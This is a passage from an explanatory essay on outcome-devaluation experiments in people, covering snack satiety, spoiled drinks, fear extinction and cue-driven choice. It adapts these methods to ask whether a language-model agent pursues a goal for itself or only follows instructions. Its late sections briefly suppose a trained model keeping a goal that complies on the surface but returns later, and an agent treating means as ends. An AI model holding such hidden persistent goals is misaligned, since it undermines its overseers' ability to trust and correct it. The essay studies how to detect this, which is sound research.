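Earlier studies of sated participants also included a manipulation check, but they relied on the group average. For example, ten people might all rate a snack at 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, and after a meal of it, four might rate it at −4 and six at 3. The average falls from 4 to 0.2, which looks like a thorough devaluation, but six of the ten still like the snack almost as much as before. If those six keep pressing for it, a researcher who looks only at the average will think they have formed a habit.

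Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore reexamined the individual ratings from the two large snack studies. In both, participants whose liking for the eaten snack had fallen further, relative to the other snack, tended to reduce their pressing for it more (correlations of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's). Changes in hunger had no such relationship with pressing.

In Gera and colleagues' study, people who hardly adjusted rated the eaten snack higher after the meal than people who did adjust. In Pool's data, they seemed instead to have lost more of their liking for the other snack, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Either pattern could produce a score near zero even in someone whose pressing was goal-directed, because that person might still want both snacks as much as before or have lost interest in both equally.

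These correlations are modest. The square of 0.32 is about 0.10, so the ratings account for roughly a tenth of the variation in how participants ranked on adjustment, and the figure for the sated participants is lower. Some of the weakness must come from crude measurement, since each person gave only a few ratings and had three short test trials per outcome. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also chose these analyses after planning the study. Poor devaluation probably explains some of the persistence in the snack studies, but the ratings alone don't show that it explains most of it.

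A pleasantness rating can also fail to show why a participant presses. Someone who feels slightly sick at the thought of another M&M may give it a low score and still want a packet for the journey home. To check for this, the experimenter would have to ask whether the participant wanted to earn more of the snack, or have them eat each one as they earned it.

### Fast habits or snacks still worth having

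Most sated participants kept pressing. Pool explains this as a practised response triggered by the image on the screen, while Vázquez-Millán and colleagues say the participants still had some use for the snack.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues object that habits grow through repetition, so a habit should be weaker after one day than after three, and a good test should detect the difference. They add that habits would do more harm than good if a single session could firmly establish them, since people often do something for an afternoon and then need to do something else. Everyday habits also seem to form much more slowly, over weeks to months according to *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, which suggests that laboratory training may be too short and too concentrated to produce them.

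Pool and colleagues could reply that once a habit is strong enough to determine what someone does in a three-minute test, it can keep growing without changing the result. This is a reasonable explanation for the participants who hardly adjusted. But 48 of the 149 people with one day of training (32%) adjusted clearly, so longer training had plenty of room to reduce that share. After three days of training, it fell to 29% (46 of 157).

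Anxiety might have explained why so few people changed, if only relaxed participants start out goal-directed and can still form a habit. However, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues looked for the same relationship with stress and did not find it, and they report that Gera and colleagues didn't either. It is still possible that habits form quickly, but that account can no longer rely on anxiety, its best explanation for the missing effect of training.

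Brain imaging gives some support to Pool's side. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* reports a study of 199 people in which activity patterns in the left posterior putamen during early learning predicted who would later fail to adjust. Earlier research had linked the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, to habits, and in the 2009 study its activity increased with training. Johri, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Putamen Representation of Habit as Marker of Compulsivity*, also used left posterior putamen activity to tell habitual from goal-directed participants.

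The predictive activity occurred during learning, before any devaluation, so these people already differed in some way, and a failed devaluation can't fully explain their behavior. But researchers classed them as habitual based on a devaluation test, so any mistakes in that classification also affect what can be concluded from the brain data. The activity might reflect a tendency to form habits, less attention to which response earns which outcome, or a stronger appetite for the reward.

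Another possibility is that people form habits but override them when they have time to think. In the experiments in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, participants with extra training leaned towards the practised response when they answered within about half a second to a second. When they answered at two and a half to three seconds, the effect of the extra training had largely gone. Neither the snack test nor the gold test put anyone under time pressure, so participants who stopped earning gold may have had no habit, or one that the message helped them suppress. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues accept that they can't tell which.

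Even so, their result limits what fast habits can explain. The sated participants had as much time to think as the told ones, and the two groups' training was very similar. If both groups had equally strong habits that could be overridden, something must have made the sated participants less willing or less able to override them. A simple explanation is that they still had a use for the snack.

### Cigarettes for later and spoiled chocolate milk

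Other research suggests that sated people often do have such a use. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues discuss an experiment by Hogarth and Chase (2011), in which smokers who had just had their fill still responded for tobacco at a high rate when tobacco cues appeared. They attribute this to the expected return of the craving. They also cite Eder and Dignath, who found that devaluation has less effect when participants receive the outcome later and can take it home. In the original M&Ms experiment, participants ate their winnings only after leaving the scanner.

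If people keep pressing because they still have uses for the outcome, removing those uses should make them stop, even if nobody tells them anything about the outcome's value. Two studies of stress offer a rough test. In the first, by Schwabe and Wolf (2010), participants learned which symbols on a screen delivered chocolate milk and which delivered orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Participants who next went through a stressful procedure kept choosing both drinks equally, while unstressed participants less often chose the drink that matched the food they had just eaten. Schwabe and Wolf concluded that stress makes people fall back on habits.

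Buabang, Boddez and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes in Food Consumption Under Stress*, repeated the experiment but spoiled one of the drinks with Tween 20, which is colourless and odourless but tastes bad. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' desire for that drink fell from 79 to 43 after the first tasting. Participants in the stress group then held one hand in ice water for up to three minutes while the experimenter watched and a camera recorded them. The others held a hand in warm water, with nobody watching.

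The hormone that marks a stress response takes about 20 minutes to peak, so all participants had to wait before the test. During the wait, Buabang and colleagues gave them three more tastes of both drinks, because the aversion had faded too soon in an earlier study. Desire for the spoiled drink fell further, to 28.

On each test trial, participants chose between two symbols, one that had delivered a drink half the time during training and one that had never delivered it. They chose the symbol for the spoiled drink on 62% of its trials, compared with 72% for the unspoiled one. Buabang and colleagues found no sign that stress reduced this gap. They then resumed delivering the drinks, and participants still chose the spoiled drink's symbol less often, on 60% of trials compared with 73% for the other. This phase was a second manipulation check, based on what participants did when they could taste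 the result.

Buabang and colleagues suggest that stressed people may use a sweet drink to comfort themselves even when they are full, but that a foul-tasting drink would not comfort them. On this view, the stressed participants in the earlier study were seeking comfort, and the experimenters mistook this for a habit because they had devalued the drink for only one of its uses.

The two studies differ in more than the method of devaluation. Buabang and colleagues analysed only 68 of the 158 people who completed the 2023 experiment. They excluded anyone who didn't much like both drinks at the start or hadn't learned to choose the right symbols by the end of training. Schwabe and Wolf set much lower thresholds for both. People who have learned the task well and want both drinks are more likely to respond clearly to devaluation, whatever the method. The extra tastings also came after the stressful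 procedure, whereas Schwabe and Wolf's participants ate their pudding or oranges before it. Buabang and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured whether a bad taste devalues a drink more strongly than satiety does.

Despite these problems, the contrast matters for comparing told and sated participants, because both studies used experienced devaluation and still gave different results. A difference like the one between the gold and snack tasks can therefore arise without a message.

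### What changed besides the telling

The gold experiment differed from the snack experiments in at least three ways. Participants learned of the change from a message instead of a meal, they worked for money instead of food, and the outcome became harmful instead of merely unwanted. Any of these differences could have led more people to stop.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues mention the change from food to money and the lack of a comparison group that ate snacks as limitations. They also consider whether instructions alone might encourage goal-directed behaviour. They argue that this can't explain their result, because the tasks that have most clearly shown habits growing with practice also used explicit instructions. But those tasks made people respond quickly, so their results show only that instructions don't prevent habits from appearing under time pressure. Instructions might still encourage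 goal-directed behaviour when people have plenty of time.

Participants who are told that an outcome has lost its value do not always adjust well, and the conditions of the test make a large difference. In the slips-of-action test, participants also learn from the screen that an outcome now loses them points, yet the healthy volunteers in Worbe and colleagues' study made many slips under time pressure.

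In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Reed used a weaker message. He had students invest in two fictitious countries by pressing the space bar, then told them that one country's currency had fallen to a thousandth of its value. When returns depended on the number of presses, students invested less in the devalued currency. When returns became available after unpredictable intervals, as in the snack and gold tasks, the message had a limited effect unless the intervals were short.

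Reed's message made the currency almost worthless but did not turn it into a loss. Each press cost one unit of that currency, so a student who kept investing lost practically nothing. This may be why some students carried on. But the gold task also used fairly short intervals, so the timing of rewards could account for part of the difference between the two results.

| Study | How the outcome lost value | What a further response would earn | Result |
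|---|---|---|---|
| Pool and colleagues | Eating a snack until full | A snack to eat, keep or leave | 94 of 306 adjusted clearly |
| Schwabe and Wolf | Eating food of the same flavour until full | A drink they might still enjoy | Unstressed participants adjusted, stressed ones did not |
| Buabang and colleagues | Tasting a spoiled drink | A drink that tastes bad | Participants adjusted, with no detectable effect of stress |
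| Reed, interval schedules | A message about a collapsed currency | Almost nothing | Limited adjustment unless intervals were short |
| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | A message about gold | A loss of money | 71 of 107 adjusted strongly, most others partly |

Across these five studies, how bad the outcome became predicts the result better than whether anyone told participants about the change. Participants adjusted when responding again would bring a foul taste or lose them money, but the results were more mixed when it would bring something they could ignore or save. Five studies with different tasks and scoring can't establish a rule, but they count against the simpler idea that people stop because they have been told.

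None of these experiments varied only how participants learned of the change. One of de Wit's two snack experiments comes closest. After the sated participants took the usual test, they took a version of the slips-of-action test in which they were told to respond only for the snack they found more desirable. The instruction was added to the meal, and it always came second and with a different task, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if the instruction had replaced the meal.

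A cleaner experiment would keep the gold bars and change only how participants learn that they have lost their value. After the same training, half would read that each bar now costs 10 cents. The other half would see no message, but would receive a series of gold bars without pressing anything and watch their balance fall by 10 cents each time. Both groups would then rate gold and diamonds and take the same test without feedback. If the told participants cut back on gold more than participants in the other group who rated it just as low, the message would have had an effect beyond that of the loss itself. If the two groups cut back equally, the large drop in the 2026 experiment probably had more to do with the money at stake than with the message.

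## Responses that an instruction leaves unchanged in people

Even if both groups in that experiment cut back on gold equally, the message and the falling balance could have affected them differently, because people who match on one response can still differ on another. Olsson and Phelps found such a case in a 2004 experiment on fear, which Mertens, Boddez and colleagues describe in *A review on the effects of verbal instructions in human fear conditioning*.

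Participants learned to fear a picture of a face in one of three ways. Some received an electric shock after seeing it, some watched a film of another person getting shocked, and some were only told that a shock would follow. The experimenters measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly in anticipation. When the face was clearly visible, all three groups reacted about equally. On other trials, the face appeared very briefly and another picture immediately replaced it, so participants weren't aware of having seen it. People who had felt a shock or watched someone else get one still reacted, but people who had only been told about the shock did not.

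Schulz and Scheuber conclude that how a response came about can matter even when the response looks the same. Participants who were only told about the shock may have had to recognise the face before they could apply what they had heard. Alternatively, their fear may have been slightly weaker all along, and a barely visible face may be a harder test that exposes small differences. In either case, an experimenter who used only clearly visible faces would have found no difference between hearing about a shock and getting one.

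### Telling people that the shocks are over

Olsson and Phelps created a fear with words, but in instructed extinction, researchers create it with real shocks and then tell participants that there will be no more. Luck and Lipp (2016) review these experiments, which go back to 1937, in *Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning*. Typically, participants see two pictures, and a shock follows only one of them, until they react more strongly to that one. The experimenter then tells half of the participants that the shocks are over, often while removing the electrode. The other half get a similar visit but aren't told this. Everyone then sees the pictures again without shocks.

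The experiments are useful here because they measure how one sentence affects several responses that the same experience produced. As with the disconnected wrist electrode, though, they don't quite test outcome devaluation.

Skin conductance often changes as soon as people are told that no more shocks will come. Mowrer reported in 1938 that the response stopped when the shock electrode was removed and returned when it was reattached. Luck and Lipp find that the instruction also reduces people's expectation of a shock, the change in their heart rate, and the reflex of pulling a finger away. Some of these effects take several trials to appear.

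People blink at a sudden loud noise, and they blink harder when they are afraid. This effect of fear on blinking can outlast the expectation of a shock. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt compared the blink reflex with other measures in *Instructed extinction differentially affects the emotional and cognitive expression of associative fear*. Once participants were told that the shocks would stop, they immediately stopped expecting them, and their skin conductance no longer differed between the two pictures. They still blinked harder during the picture that used to precede a shock, and this difference did not disappear until the third trial. In the group that was told nothing, it lasted for 11 trials.

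In *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020) compared three groups of 40 students. They told the first group nothing, told the second that the shocks were over, and told the third the same while also removing the electrode. Skin conductance was lower from the first trial in both groups that heard the shocks were over. Blinks weakened gradually in all three groups. They weakened most slowly in the group that heard nothing, and slightly faster in the group without the electrode than in the group that had only the message.

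The next day, the experimenters showed everyone the pictures again, at first without the electrode. Students blinked harder during the picture that had once preceded a shock, even though no shock could reach them. Their skin conductance did not differ between pictures until the electrode was back in place. The previous day's message had no detectable effect on either difference.

Wendt and colleagues point out that the two measures also differ in timing. Skin conductance rises when the picture appears, while the noise that triggers the blink comes later, closer to when a shock would arrive. The blink may persist because the danger seems nearer, so its persistence doesn't show that it depends on a process instructions can't affect.

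The third experiment in *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* found a smaller difference between skin conductance and blinking. On the first trial after the message and the removal of the electrode, neither measure clearly distinguished the dangerous cue from the safe one. But participants still blinked harder during the dangerous cue than at the noise alone.

### Still disliking the picture

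Of these measures, dislike of the picture changes least when people are told that the shocks are over. In several experiments by Luck and Lipp, participants rated each picture while it was on the screen. Those told that the shocks were over still rated the picture that had preceded the shocks as less pleasant, and the gap was similar in participants who had been told nothing.

Luck and Lipp also described the procedure to other people and asked them to predict the results. These people expected the physical reactions to stay the same and the picture to become more pleasant. Both predictions were wrong, so the real participants probably weren't just responding the way the instructions seemed to call for.

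Wendt and colleagues are less certain about the ratings. Their data neither clearly showed that the message reduced dislike nor supported the claim that it had no effect. They also collected ratings only at the end of each phase, when participants had already seen the pictures many times without shocks.

Words can change the dislike if they are about the picture itself. Luck and Lipp report that information about how pleasant the picture was removed the dislike, whereas information about the shocks had not. This helps explain why the dislike can persist after people are told that the shocks are over. They have good reason to stop expecting shocks, but little reason to like a picture that used to come with them.

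### Snakes, severe pain and fears learned from words

Most of the eight studies that Luck and Lipp discuss suggest that fear of snakes and spiders also resists the message. In one of their own experiments, the same participants learned to expect shocks after pictures of these animals and after pictures of birds or fish. The message removed the skin conductance difference for the birds and fish, but part of it remained for the snakes and spiders. The results across studies are inconsistent, though, because some found the remaining response in the first few seconds after the picture appeared and others found it only later, just before the shock was due. Fear of angry faces and pointed guns did not resist the message when researchers tested it directly.

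Fear learned from very painful shocks may be another exception. In 1964, Bridger and Mandel gave one group such shocks and only threatened another group with them. When they announced that there would be no shocks from then on, the threatened group stopped reacting to the warning light but the shocked group did not. Bridger and Mandel concluded that an instruction can remove fear caused by a threat alone, but not fear caused by painful shocks.

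Later results don't support such a simple rule. Bridger and Mandel themselves found in 1965 that the message reduced reactions after painful shocks but did not remove them at once. In 1978, Hugdahl compared people who had received shocks with people who had only heard a warning. In both groups, the message removed the early skin conductance response to circles and triangles but not to snakes and spiders, so its effect depended more on what people feared than on how they had learned to fear it.

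### How a cue prompts a choice

People don't choose to sweat or blink, so a more direct question for outcome devaluation is whether a cue can make people work for something they no longer want. A cue linked to an outcome tends to prompt the response that earns that outcome. This tendency is cue-driven choice (called Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in the literature).

In the first experiment of *Evidence of a goal-directed process in human Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* (Seabrooke, Le Pelley and colleagues, 2017), participants learned that one key earned points towards crisps and another earned points towards popcorn. No pictures of food appeared during this training. In the test, participants saw a photograph of crisps, a photograph of popcorn or a plain grey rectangle, and then chose a key. Nobody had told them which key to press for which photograph, but people in such tests tend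 to choose the key that earns the food in the picture.

A common explanation is that the photograph brings crisps to mind, and the thought of crisps prompts people to press the key that earned them. If the food's value plays no part in this, the photograph should prompt that key press just as much after the crisps have become disgusting.

Before the test, Seabrooke and colleagues coated one of two foods in a paste of ground cloves and olive oil. After tasting both, participants rated their desire for the coated one about 5 points lower than for the other, on a scale from 1 to 7. The experimenters also warned them that they would have to eat all the food they earned, but nobody did.

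The 50 participants analysed chose the good food about three quarters of the time overall. But the photograph of the spoiled food raised choice of that food by about 13 percentage points compared with the grey rectangle. The photograph of the good food raised choice of the good food by about 19 points. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the photographs seemed to raise choice of the food they showed regardless of its value.

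Seabrooke and colleagues doubted this conclusion because the test leaves less room for the good food's cue to have an effect. If someone already chooses good crisps on 75% of trials with the grey rectangle, a photograph of crisps can raise that figure by only 25 percentage points. They choose spoiled popcorn on the other 25% of trials, so a photograph of popcorn could raise that figure by up to 75 points. This imbalance grows as the other food becomes more disgusting.

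Their second experiment avoided the problem by using two foods for each key and later spoiling one of them. Every test trial showed two photographs, one of a good food from one key and one of a spoiled food from the other. If photographs triggered key presses regardless of the foods' value, their effects should have cancelled out. Instead, participants strongly preferred the key for the good food. They chose a given key about 74 percentage points more often when it had earned the good food shown than when it had earned the spoiled one.

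The third experiment pitted the value of the pictured foods against the number of them linked to each key. For example, both keys earned cashew nuts, but only the left key earned crisps and only the right key earned popcorn. The experimenters spoiled the crisps and popcorn but not the nuts. When photographs of nuts and crisps appeared together, the left key was linked to both foods and the right key only to the nuts, so automatic triggering should have favoured the left key. Participants mostly pressed the right key, which avoided the spoiled crisps.

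People clearly can take an outcome's value into account when a cue is present. Rats did not in an earlier experiment by Rescorla, similar to the second of these experiments, but Seabrooke and colleagues note that the rats' food may have kept some of its value.

### Why anyone would choose the spoiled food

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that participants treat a photograph as a hint about which food is available. This is reasonable because only one food had been available on each training trial, and choosing the wrong key earned nothing. Participants might then weigh how likely each key is to earn food against how much they want that food.

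In an invented example, good crisps are worth 10 to a participant and spoiled popcorn is worth 2. With the grey rectangle, both seem equally likely to be available:

- crisps: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- popcorn: 0.5 × 2 = 1

The participant chooses crisps. When the popcorn photograph appears, popcorn seems 90% likely and crisps only 10%:

- crisps: 0.1 × 10 = 1
- popcorn: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

The participant now chooses the spoiled popcorn. This choice is goal-directed, but it only makes sense if the popcorn is still worth something. If having to eat it makes it worth −2, the popcorn key scores −1.8 and the participant should stick with crisps, whatever the photograph shows. The explanation therefore requires that participants in the first experiment didn't mind earning spoiled food, perhaps because they doubted anyone would make them eat it.

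### Drinking the lemonade now or taking it home

Eder and Dignath (2016) had already varied this in *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*. Participants could press one key for red lemonade and another for yellow, as often as they liked. They had learned to associate pictures of ingredients, such as mint or honey, with each drink. Before the lemonade lost any value, seeing pictures of a drink's ingredients made participants press more for that drink.

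The experimenters then spoiled one lemonade with Tween 20, the foul-tasting additive that Buabang and colleagues later used. In the first experiment, participants had to drink what they earned after each block. They pressed for the spoiled lemonade 3.5 times per trial when the screen showed its ingredients and 3.2 times when it showed a neutral picture. The cue for the spoiled lemonade had lost its effect, while the cue for the good lemonade still worked.

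In the second experiment, participants expected to take their lemonade home in bottles. They again pressed for the spoiled drink 3.2 times per trial when shown a neutral picture, but 6.9 times when shown a picture of its ingredients. The statistical evidence for this increase is modest, and the comparison is between two separate experiments. Still, both experiments used the same additive and led to the same low rate of pressing with a neutral picture. They differed in whether participants would have to drink the lemonade.

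These experiments also challenge the idea that a cue works by hinting that an outcome is available. Eder and Dignath told participants that the picture on the screen did not affect how much lemonade they earned. The cues still influenced them, so some of the effect may be automatic, or participants may not have fully believed the instruction.

### Telling people that the outcome has lost its value

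Instructions have produced equally mixed results. Eder and Dignath describe an experiment by Allman and colleagues (2010) in which participants traded in a simulated stock market and learned which symbols went with which currencies. When the experimenters announced that one currency was worthless, its symbol stopped prompting participants to earn it.

*Asymmetrical effects of posttraining outcome revaluation on outcome-selective Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer of control* (Eder and Dignath, 2016) reports a similar experiment in which the announcement weakened the effect but did not remove it. Participants earned three currencies that they could exchange for euros. An alert then announced that one had become worthless and another had doubled in value. Before the alert, participants pressed for the currency that later became worthless 33.6 times per trial when its symbol appeared and 8.5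 times when a neutral symbol appeared. Afterwards, they pressed 13.4 and 6.7 times, so the symbol's effect fell from about 25 extra presses to about 7.

Health warnings had even less influence on cue-driven choice. In *Failing to pay heed to health warnings in a food-associated environment* (2018), Verhoeven, Watson and de Wit warned participants about one of two foods. With no food cue on the screen, participants worked more for the food they considered healthier. When a cue appeared, they favoured the food it signalled, regardless of the warning. The result was the same whether the warning came before or after they learned what the cues meant.

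| Experiment | How the outcome lost value | What a further response would bring | Effect of the cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhoeven and colleagues | Health warning | Food that is less healthy but tastes the same | Remained |
| Allman and colleagues | Announcement | Worthless money | Gone |
| Eder and Dignath, currencies | Announcement | Worthless money | Weaker |
| Eder and Dignath, bottled lemonade | Bad taste | A foul drink they could leave | Remained |
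| Eder and Dignath, lemonade drunk at once | Bad taste | A foul drink they had to swallow | Gone |
| Seabrooke and colleagues, one photograph | Bad taste | Spoiled food they had supposedly agreed to eat | Remained |
| Seabrooke and colleagues, two photographs | Bad taste | The same | Choice followed value |

Telling people that an outcome has lost its value has sometimes removed the cue's effect and sometimes left it intact, and so has letting them taste it. The method therefore can't explain the pattern by itself, and the strength of the devaluation explains more of it. Devaluation is weaker when a health warning leaves the food's taste unchanged, or when people can throw away a bottle of bad lemonade, than when they have to swallow a bad drink.

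The strength of the devaluation doesn't explain everything either. The cloves made the food very unappealing, yet a single photograph still influenced choice. That may be because participants never had to eat what they earned, whereas the lemonade drinkers had already emptied their cups after an earlier test and knew the experimenter was serious. The photographs also showed the food before it was spoiled. Announcing that money had lost its value worked better than the cloves did in the test with one photograph, even though worthless money is only neutral. People may think of a currency mainly in terms of what it buys, so its symbol tempts them less once it buys nothing.

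None of these experiments used both routes on the same outcome, so they can't separate the effect of the route from that of strength.

### Brain responses after a meal

Experienced devaluation can also leave some responses unchanged. In *Devaluation insensitivity of event related potentials associated with food cues* (2026), participants ate one food until sated and then did a learning task with food rewards. The researchers also recorded event-related potentials, which are brief changes in the brain's electrical activity after an event such as the appearance of a picture. Participants' performance suggested that the food no longer had value for them, but their brain responses to pictures of it were unaffected.

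People who are full often still place some value on a snack, but their task performance here is evidence against that explanation. The brain responses might reflect what the food is or how familiar it looks, which a meal doesn't change. The study also had no group that was only told the food was worthless, so it can't show whether experiencing the loss of value leaves more of this response intact than being told about it.

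Cue-driven responding can also survive satiety. In *Satiety does not abolish Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer but accelerates devaluation in humans*, a dispenser gave participants real food during the task. When participants ate large portions right away, their responding declined faster, but food cues still influenced it. A response that persists is therefore not enough to show that someone was only told about a change and did not experience it.

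### Comparing the two routes on several measures

Researchers need more than one measure to find out whether being told that an outcome is worthless has the same effect as learning it from experience. In the experiment with gold bars, they could add trials that show a picture of gold or diamonds above the keys, and ask participants how much they like the image that used to signal gold. They could also test participants again the next day without repeating the message. The told and experienced groups might both stop earning gold on the first day, but only one might start again when the picture appears. For a language model, the additional measures could include its internal activity.

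The researchers should choose these measures in advance, because a long enough list will produce some difference by chance. They also need to know that each measure can detect a change in value. If people's liking for the image stays the same in both groups, the question may be too crude. Luck and Lipp's ratings are more informative here, because they did change when the information was about the picture itself.

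## What stopping or carrying on after an instruction can show

The main measure in an outcome devaluation test is whether the agent stops. Several competing explanations predict that it will stop after an instruction, so an extra measure helps only if they predict different results on it.

Suppose the agent with two buttons has learned by pressing them that the left one brings blue tokens and the right one red tokens. It then reads "Blue tokens are now worthless" and stops pressing the left button. One possible explanation, the pursuit hypothesis, is that the agent wanted blue tokens for itself and now values them less.

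An agent may also stop pressing the left button without ever having cared about tokens. On this instruction-following explanation, it takes the message that blue tokens are worthless as a sign of what it should do, and it avoids the left button because it knows that button brings blue tokens.

The agent might also avoid anything that the message describes as bad. Under this wording hypothesis, it doesn't need to know what outcome each button produces. If the message described blue as bad, the agent would avoid a blue button, or the word "blue", just as readily.

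### Comparing the predictions

A researcher can compare two explanations by dividing the probability of the result under one by its probability under the other. This is the likelihood ratio, and it shows how far the result should shift the odds between them:

odds after = odds before × P(stops | pursuit) / P(stops | instruction-following)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent that wants blue tokens stops 95% of the time after the message, and an agent that merely follows instructions stops 93% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.93, or about 1.02. If a researcher thought the two explanations equally likely, seeing the agent stop would raise the probability that it wants the tokens from 50% to 50.5%. A researcher who started at 20% would end at 20.3%.

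Repeating the test hardly helps. If both percentages were exactly right and the agent did want the tokens, the researcher would typically need about 680 runs to reach odds of ten to one. But nobody can predict either percentage to within two points, and a small error could easily reverse the conclusion.

Schulz and Scheuber recount that research on learned helplessness had the same problem for decades. Animals that couldn't escape electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. They might have learned that nothing they did mattered, or passivity might be the default response to long shocks, and animals suppress it once they learn they have control. Both accounts predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

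Amat and colleagues finally found a way to test whether helplessness is learned or is the default response, using an experiment for which the two accounts predicted different results. They silenced a region at the front of rats' brains while the rats ended shocks by turning a wheel. If helplessness has to be learned, these rats should have coped well later, because they had been able to end the shocks. The next day, the rats were as passive as those that had never had control, which supported the default account.

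### What the agent must know in order to stop

The told test provides better evidence against the wording hypothesis and against habit. The table compares four explanations, again with invented numbers, starting from equal probabilities.

| Explanation | Chance that the agent stops | Probability before the test | Probability after it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 95% | 25% | 44.6% |
| Instruction-following | 93% | 25% | 43.7% |
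| Wording | 15% | 25% | 7.0% |
| Habit | 10% | 25% | 4.7% |

The last two rows have low chances of stopping because the message doesn't mention the left button. An agent that only reacts to the word "blue" has no reason to avoid that button, and an agent acting from habit keeps pressing it whatever the tokens are worth. To stop, the agent has to combine the message with its knowledge of what the button brings. If it reliably stops pressing the left button but still presses for red tokens, the researcher can rule out a pure habit and a reaction to the wording alone.

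This argument works only if the message does not specify what to do. Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning*, gave the slips-of-action test to healthy people and to patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Like most experimenters who use this test, they told participants what to do about a devalued fruit ("withhold your key press"), so participants did not have to work that out from its loss of value.

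Some of the boxes had the same fruit on the front and inside. For these, the healthy participants pressed for devalued fruit on 23% of trials, compared with 49% for ordinary boxes with two different fruits. They also remembered the matching pairs better, which may explain the difference. But a participant could do well on matching boxes just by avoiding any picture recently shown with a cross through it, as the wording hypothesis predicts.

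The agent must also have learned by experience which action brings which outcome. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes an experiment in which people learned to choose between abstract patterns. The devaluation test then measured whether they would respond at all for a devalued option. The researchers recognised that participants might have relied on general information from the instructions instead of what they had learned from their choices, and ran a second experiment. If a language model's prompt includes the sentence "the left button brings blue tokens", stopping shows only that the model can combine that sentence with the instruction that blue tokens are worthless.

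The words "left" and "blue" appear close together even in a record of the agent's own presses. After a message that blue tokens are worthless, an agent might therefore avoid the left button through a loose association between the words. To test for this, the experimenter needs a comparison message that mentions blue tokens without lowering their value.

Stopping is also better evidence of how the agent behaves after the message than of how it behaved before. Watson and colleagues point out that participants usually hear that a new phase is starting, and that this change of context may itself bring back goal-directed control. Someone might press out of habit throughout training and only start thinking about the tokens after reading the message.

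### Wanting tokens and wanting to do as asked

An agent that follows instructions can also be goal-directed. Its goal is to do as it was asked, so it presses for blue tokens while getting them fulfils a request and stops when getting them no longer does.

Choices alone often don't reveal whether a person wants something as an end or as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that learns Alice's preferences by watching her choices and sees her choose vegetables. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she prefers the taste of ice cream and chose vegetables for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. The paper finds that common methods of learning goals from choices can't tell these cases apart, and that an agent that treats means as ends can produce very bad outcomes in some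 environments.

For the agent with the buttons, the distinction matters most once the request is gone. An agent that collected blue tokens only because someone asked might stop as promptly after the message as one that wants them for itself. But in a new conversation where nobody mentions the tokens, only the second agent has a reason to collect them.

### Where the goal came from and how it lost value

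What we can learn from an agent's stopping depends on where its goal came from as well as how the outcome was devalued. A goal that a language model acquired in training corresponds to an appetite or wish that a person had before the experiment.

| | Devaluation by telling | Devaluation by experience |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set by a prompt or an experimenter | Person: the experimenter asks for watermelons, then crosses them out. Model: the prompt asks for blue tokens, and a later line calls them worthless. | Person: the experimenter asks for a high balance, and each gold bar turns out to lower it. Model: the prompt asks for a high balance, and the results of its actions show blue tokens lowering it. |
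| Goal from appetite, earlier life or training | Person: someone who loves crisps hears that the packet is contaminated. Model: reward training has left it pursuing blue tokens, and a message calls them worthless. | Person: someone who loves crisps eats them until sated or tastes a spoiled one. Model: further training no longer rewards it for getting blue tokens. |

When one prompt sets the goal and another cancels it, the experimenter is testing whether the agent updates on instructions. To pass, a person has to understand the new rule, remember which response it applies to, and hold back in time, while a model has to give a later line of text priority over an earlier one. These abilities are useful, and a developer would want to know if a model lacked them. But the outcome's value came from the experimenter's request, so the result isn't evidence that the agent wanted the outcome for itself.

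When a prompt sets the goal and only experience shows that an action no longer serves it, the agent has to notice this for itself. What stopping or carrying on shows depends on the exact request. If the prompt is "collect as many blue tokens as you can", a falling balance is no reason to stop, because carrying on is what the prompt asks for. If the prompt asks for a high balance, stopping shows that the person or model has learned from the results and used that to pursue the assigned goal. The model's experience is a record in its context, and its weights don't change.

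A message about an outcome that the agent already pursued is harder to interpret. A person who loves crisps will probably leave a contaminated packet alone, but her friends still know she likes crisps because she buys them every week. A reward-trained model may have learned both to collect blue tokens and to do what people ask. If it stops collecting tokens after the message, it may now value them less, or its training to follow instructions may have overridden a tendency to collect them that is still intact and could return in the next conversation.

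Devaluing a trained goal by experience comes closest to the rat experiments, because the agent reads nothing it could follow as an instruction. But an experimenter can easily spoil this version by letting the model press the left button during the unrewarded phase, since further training may then weaken the press directly, without changing what the tokens are worth to the model. Experimenters avoided a similar problem with rats by feeding them the pellets away from the lever. A person who eats a bowl of crisps also learns nothing about the button that earned them. So the model would need to receive the worthless tokens through some action other than pressing the left button.

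Real agents don't always fit into one row. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent moved through grid worlds towards a goal given in its prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But keys also influenced it in layouts where picking one up achieved nothing. The researchers conjecture that the prompted goal was competing with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. An agent like this could drop the goal in its prompt on request and still be drawn to the key.

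### Participants who want to be helpful

People in experiments also respond to what they think the experimenter wants. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis "demand characteristics". These cues include rumours about the study, the laboratory itself and the order of the procedure. Orne argued that participants usually want to be "good subjects" whose results are useful, and that they often act on this wish without being aware of it.

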